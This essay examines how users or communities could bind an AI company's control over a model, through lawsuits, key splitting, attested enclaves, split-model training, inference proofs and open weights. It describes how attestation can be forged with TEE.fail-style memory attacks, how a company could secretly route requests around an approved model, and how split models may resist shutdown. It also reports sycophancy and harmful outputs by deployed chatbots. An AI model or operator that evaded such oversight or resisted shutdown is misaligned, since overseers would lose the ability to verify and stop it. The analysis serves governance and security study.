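OpenAI's 2023 crisis is the best evidence that legal rights give little control to those who don't also control a company's staff and systems. The board needed hundreds of people to keep working for it, and no legal right could make them. The best evidence against this view is that in 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control under pressure from state attorneys general, who had no engineers, servers or weights. OpenAI wanted to reorganize, and its investors wanted certainty that no state would challenge the result.

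A legal right is therefore most useful for stopping something that needs a signature, such as a merger or a new class of shares, and less useful for getting a model changed. Suppose the chatbot company's charter binds it to the users' ban on political messages, and in September of an election year the company quietly sends requests for such messages to a model without the ban. Someone has to notice, have standing (the legal right to bring the case), and persuade a judge. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but only if the evidence is already available. If the case takes as long as Musk's, the ruling will come more than a year after the election.

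The people with the evidence usually lack standing. An engineer at the company might know about the switch but have no right to sue over it. A stockholder with $2 million in shares might be able to sue but be unaware of the switch, and would have little reason to complain if the messages were profitable. Stockholders can ask a Delaware court for some internal records, but they must first show a proper purpose, and the records they get may not cover routing.

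Once a court issues an order, the key holders have good reason to obey it. OpenAI's employees could defy their board because they were free to quit, but an engineer who switched off a filter against a court order would risk fines or jail for contempt, and so would the executive who asked for it.

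## What could make a collective decision binding

A court order comes only after someone has noticed a broken promise, sued and won. Some engineers are trying to build systems that would stop a company from running an unapproved model, or at least expose it if it did. If those systems fail, a community can take a copy of a model and leave, or withhold something the company needs.

### Splitting a key among several people

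Threshold cryptography divides a secret key so that a minimum number of people must cooperate to use it. The standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a curve. Suppose the key is the number 42 and any four of seven people should be able to recover it. Choose a cubic that equals 42 at zero, such as

*f*(*x*) = *x*³ − 2*x*² + 3*x* + 42,

and give each person one point on it. The seven shares are 44, 48, 60, 86, 132, 204 and 308. Four points determine a cubic, so the first four people can compute

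4 × 44 − 6 × 48 + 4 × 60 − 86 = 42.

The first three holders know only that the key is 128 minus a share they haven't seen. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so three shares reveal nothing about the key.

The chatbot company could make collective control over custody of the weights binding by encrypting its model and splitting the key into seven shares, any four of which would unlock it. If the company gave four shares to users' representatives and kept three, it would need at least one representative's help to unlock the model on a new server. The computation takes a fraction of a second, so the difficulty is mostly in organizing people. Four shareholders must be reachable whenever a server needs the key, and if four lose their shares, nobody can ever read the encrypted file again.

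The scheme protects nothing if one party already has an unencrypted copy of the weights. The company trained the model, so it had such a copy before it encrypted anything. If an engineer kept a backup, the company can load it and ignore all seven shareholders, and the company has no way to prove that no backup exists. Unlocking the model creates the same problem, because an ordinary server must decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever runs the server can then copy them.

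### Hardware that reports what it is running

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is meant to close that gap. It is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's administrator cannot read the contents. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that an enclave can also produce a signed attestation of the code it ran. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature remotely and compare the fingerprint with an approved one.

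Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, connect this to collective decisions. Their system encrypts an application's data and lets a smart contract determine which software gets the key:

1. Developers publish a new version and submit its fingerprint to the contract.
2. Whoever governs the contract, which could be a multisig or a DAO, approves the fingerprint.
3. A server running the new version asks a key service for the decryption key and presents its attestation.
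4. The key service, which runs in enclaves of its own, releases the key only if the fingerprint is on the contract's approved list.

A company could protect a model's weights in the same way. If the fingerprint covered the weights, the system prompt and the filters, one vote would bind all of them, along with updates. It would not bind routing, because the company could still answer political requests from an ordinary server, using a plain copy it had kept. To prevent this, users' apps would have to refuse to connect without an attestation. Dstack ties a website's security certificate to the approved software for this purpose.

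The key service is also worth splitting. Zhou and colleagues describe two versions. In the simpler one, every machine holds the whole root key, so the service survives as long as one machine does, but a thief needs to break into only one machine to steal it. The other version uses Shamir's method to divide the key among the machines.

Much depends on who approves the fingerprints. In *On-chain Governance Model*, Phala, the company behind dstack, describes a basic setup in which a single administrator can approve new code with immediate effect. For real services, Phala recommends five to seven signers from at least two organizations, approval by two-thirds of them, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours. Lit Protocol, which manages cryptographic keys for other applications, reports that new code for its live service requires approval from a multisig's signers and a separate deployment. The signers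 can therefore block a new version but cannot put one into service.

Approvals also have to be public. *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust* describes a developer who installs code that copies users' private data and then restores the honest version, leaving no trace. Requiring more signatures doesn't solve this if the whole process is hidden. The chatbot company could similarly run an unapproved version for the last week of a campaign.

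The necessary features come with recent server chips, so checking the software and models takes more work than getting the hardware. Outsiders must be able to rebuild the software from its published code and get the same fingerprint. They also have to test each new model, because a fingerprint identifies a set of weights but can't be used to predict whether the model will write a political message.

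### The attacks of 2025

Secure hardware turned out to be weak against the machine's owner, the party that users most need to restrain. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on an attack called TEE.fail, which came a few weeks after two others, Battering RAM and WireTap. An attacker puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot and observes the encrypted data passing between them.

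The attack works because the encryption always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled result (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An attacker can therefore build a dictionary of scrambled values, watch which ones appear while the chip signs something, and work out the signing key piece by piece.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, using a device they built from secondhand equipment for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at around $170,000. The key let them sign any statement they liked. Someone checking from outside would have seen nothing wrong when they used forged attestations to defeat dstack, or when they ran an unprotected chatbot interface that passed Nvidia's checks with an attestation borrowed from another computer.

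Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing chips with an update. Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks outside what their hardware is meant to resist. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works on a project that uses these chips, estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes and concludes that users are in practice trusting the data center's operator.

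That may be acceptable. *TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centers resist these attacks better, because the attacker has to install a device on the machine itself. So attestation is much more convincing if the chatbot runs in a cloud company's building than in one the chatbot company controls. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects have begun checking where a machine is, or accepting only chips known to be in secure places. But guards don't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from an AMD server chip using software alone.

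Even unbroken hardware cannot make a company keep running a model. Whoever owns the machine can still switch it off.

### Models that nobody holds whole

A more radical approach is to train a model in pieces on many people's computers and never put the pieces together. No company would then have a complete copy to run on its own.

People often confuse this with distributed training, in which many computers share the work but may each hold a full copy of the model. The best-known example is Covenant-72B, a model trained on Bittensor. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that it was the largest training run of its kind as of March 2026, using about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round. The model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

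Every participant held a full copy of Covenant-72B. A validator scored their contributions and chose which ones to include, and the developers did the final fine-tuning themselves, offline. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's expensive B200 chips could join, but participants got no vote on how the model should behave. Control over the distributed training was mostly centralized. The developer's later dispute with Bittensor was about a different set of keys.

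Pluralis-8B comes closer to distributed control. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided its 8.6 billion weights into seven stages, so that each participant's machine held only one. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, mostly ordinary graphics cards on home internet connections. The run was 63 percent as efficient as training in a data center. But Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized". Pluralis, the company behind it, ran the software that admitted participants. Its own machines saved the backups and did all the averaging that kept copies of each stage in agreement, so the company could presumably have assembled the whole model.

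A patient participant could also collect the pieces by leaving and rejoining under new names. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by constantly changing the pieces in ways that cancel out. Suppose one piece multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 4, for a total of 24. The network doubles the first number and halves the second, giving 12 and 2, which still makes 24. Later it multiplies the first by 5 and divides the second by 5, giving 60 and 0.4. Someone who copied the first piece after the first change and the second piece after the second change has 12 and 0.4, which makes 4.8 instead of 24. The real method does this with large random matrices.

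Changing the pieces every 30 seconds slowed a small model by about 3 percent and used 10 percent more graphics memory. When Long and colleagues tried to repair a model stitched together from mismatched pieces, they needed at least 60 percent of the computing that training from scratch would take. They tested the method only on small models, in simulations on a single machine. The method also relies on most participants being honest.

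It also works only if no attacker has many machines. With seven pieces assigned at random, someone running 16 machines has about an even chance of holding all seven at once, while they still fit together. Dividing the model into more pieces lowers that chance, but each extra piece adds another trip across the internet.

Splitting a model stops people from copying it but doesn't determine who makes decisions about it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) describes a possible system in which people receive credentials to use such a model in proportion to the computing power they contributed. If those credentials also carried votes, whoever owned the most chips would have the most power, much as the largest token holders do in a DAO.

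### Proof that the right model answered

A company can also prove mathematically which model wrote a reply, without revealing the weights. It first publishes a fingerprint of the weights that voters approved. With each reply, it supplies a short proof that those weights produce that reply when given that prompt. The proof is quick to check and practically impossible to fake. Unlike an attestation, the proof doesn't depend on a chip maker or on guards.

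Producing the proof is the slow part. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which a server normally completes in under a second. Newer systems are faster, but even with a hundredfold speedup, each proof would take longer than the pass it proves.

Proving a random sample is more realistic. The company would record all its replies in a form it couldn't alter, and auditors would then choose which ones it had to prove. Suppose, as before, that 1,000 of the chatbot's million daily requests are for forbidden political messages, and the company secretly sends those to another model. A sample of 300 replies has only a 26 percent chance of including one of them. Auditors would need about 3,000 replies for a 95 percent chance, which would take one machine a month to prove at zkLLM's speed.

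Several independent operators could instead run the same model and compare answers, which is far cheaper. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that one honest operator is enough to expose a mismatch. But each operator would need access to the weights, so adding operators increases the risk of a leak.

Proofs help with updates and routing, the control points where a company can most easily evade a vote, but they cannot block anything. If the company stops supplying them, users have good evidence of a breach, but somebody still has to act on it.

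### Taking a copy and leaving

Open weights avoid most of these difficulties because a community no longer needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer cannot cut off access. The community can run its own copy, write the system prompt, set the filters, retrain the model and decide when to retire it.

Some of these models come from public institutions. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also published the code and training data so that others could reproduce or change their work. At two bytes per weight, the larger version takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on two high-end chips, which a city or a group of libraries could afford.

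Spain has a similar project called ALIA, which offers open models in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. Cominassi and Bani, in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, cite it as an example of what public money can achieve, but warn that a taxpayer-funded model can still be closed to inspection and shaped by whoever builds it. Publishing the weights solves the first problem, but the institutions that train the models will still decide on the next version without giving Swiss or Spanish residents a vote.

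A community with its own copy of a model still lacks the means to make a much better one. Covenant-72B used an average of at least 135 B200 chips to reach roughly the level of a 2023 model. If the developer stops publishing new versions, the community's copy will fall behind. However, the Decentralization Research Center concluded from 36 interviews that alternatives to the leading companies don't need to match their best models. A court's translation service or a library's research assistant may work well for years on an older model, but a community that wants the most capable system available will have to go back to the companies.

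Open weights also give a group no power over anyone outside it. Suppose 90 percent of the members of a cooperative vote to ban political messages. The other 10 percent can download the same weights and run them without the ban, because the majority controls only its own copies. A smaller example is Apertus, whose developers advise users to check every six months for a filter that removes personal data people have asked to have deleted, but have no technical way to make anyone install it.

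As with separate rules for each group, this is fine until a copy affects other people. When voters receive targeted messages written by a model, the model is easier to regulate if one company hosts it, because a regulator can give that company orders.

### Leverage without keys

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, announced a two-week trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles on its mobile site. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*, the editors' reaction was overwhelmingly negative. One warned of "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation". The foundation paused the plan a day later.

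The editors had no control over the servers, and no rule required the foundation to listen. But volunteers write the articles, check them and remove vandalism, and the foundation could not hire enough people to replace them. The editors were already organized, with public discussion pages where hundreds could respond within hours. Because Wikipedia's text is free to reuse, editors who left could take all of it with them.

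The pause was still the foundation's decision, and the foundation said it remained interested in AI summaries. Editors have firmer control over what goes into the articles. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia's editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions. They can enforce the ban themselves because they edit and delete the text.

The editors' leverage has limits. In May 2026 the foundation disbanded a six-person team that built software tools for editors, while staff were trying to form a union. More than 800 editors pledged to stop work if the union called a strike, though a pledge puts less pressure on an organization than a strike does. In July the foundation still declined to recognize the union voluntarily, according to the union, Wiki Workers United. Days earlier, the foundation's chief executive had said there would be a union if most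 eligible staff wanted one.

AI users rarely have anything comparable. They can cancel, but that works only if enough of them do it together. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million subscribers at $20 a month, and a policy they dislike earns the company an extra $50 million. If 1 percent of them cancel for six months, the company loses $12 million and keeps the policy. More than 4 percent would have to cancel to make the policy unprofitable. The users who got GPT-4o back were unusually attached to it, and even they kept it for only six months.

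Users also supply a kind of labor through their ratings and conversations. In theory, they could withhold ratings or give misleading ones. But a company can ignore user ratings and pay professionals instead, while Wikipedia could never replace its editors this way.

Some groups are harder to replace, as OpenAI's employees showed in 2023. The 2,500 people who recorded Māori speech for Te Hiku Media might have similar power if Te Hiku needed more recordings, because few others could provide them. People who contribute computers to a split model could stop it if everyone holding the same piece left together. The chatbot's users would have the most leverage if they organized before the company had what it needed from them, and made their data or subscriptions conditional on a vote.

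### When a repair can't wait

A system that stops a company from changing a model without permission also stops the company from fixing it without permission. Phala's recommended delay of 24 to 72 hours applies even to withdrawing code that everyone knows is dangerous. Phala says this is intentional, because every change should be visible before it takes effect. But the instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler were live for 16 hours, and under such a rule they would have stayed live for at least another day after someone found them.

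The same rule would have given people at least a day to notice the instructions before they went live, and it would probably have stopped the unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt in May. But a delay also prolongs the harm when a model is already doing damage, so it makes little sense to delay fixes for as long as changes that could make the model worse.

One solution is to make it easier to stop the chatbot than to change it. Any two of seven signers could pause it at once or return it to a version that voters had already approved, while a new version would need four signers and a 48-hour wait. The two-signer rule would have covered OpenAI's main fix for GPT-4o's sycophancy, which was to restore the previous version. A pause should expire after a few days unless a majority renews it, so that two signers can't keep the service shut down out of spite. DAOs give their guardians similar powers,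 and some have let guardians keep those powers too long.

Going back to an approved version doesn't help when every approved version has the same flaw. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had to train a new classifier, and there was no older version of Fable 5 to go back to. With a binding vote, users would have had to choose between leaving the model offline and approving a repair that few people had had time to study. Most would probably have trusted the company's engineers, which seems reasonable for a day or two.

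The objection is much stronger against models whose weights are split up so that nobody holds all of them. Long and colleagues warn that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and could protect someone running a harmful service from a takedown. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model and enforce rules on its use. But to switch it off, all the operators holding copies of a particular piece would have to stop, and operators who earned money from each request would have a reason not to. Before training such a model, a community should settle how to stop it, because afterwards there may be nobody able to do so.
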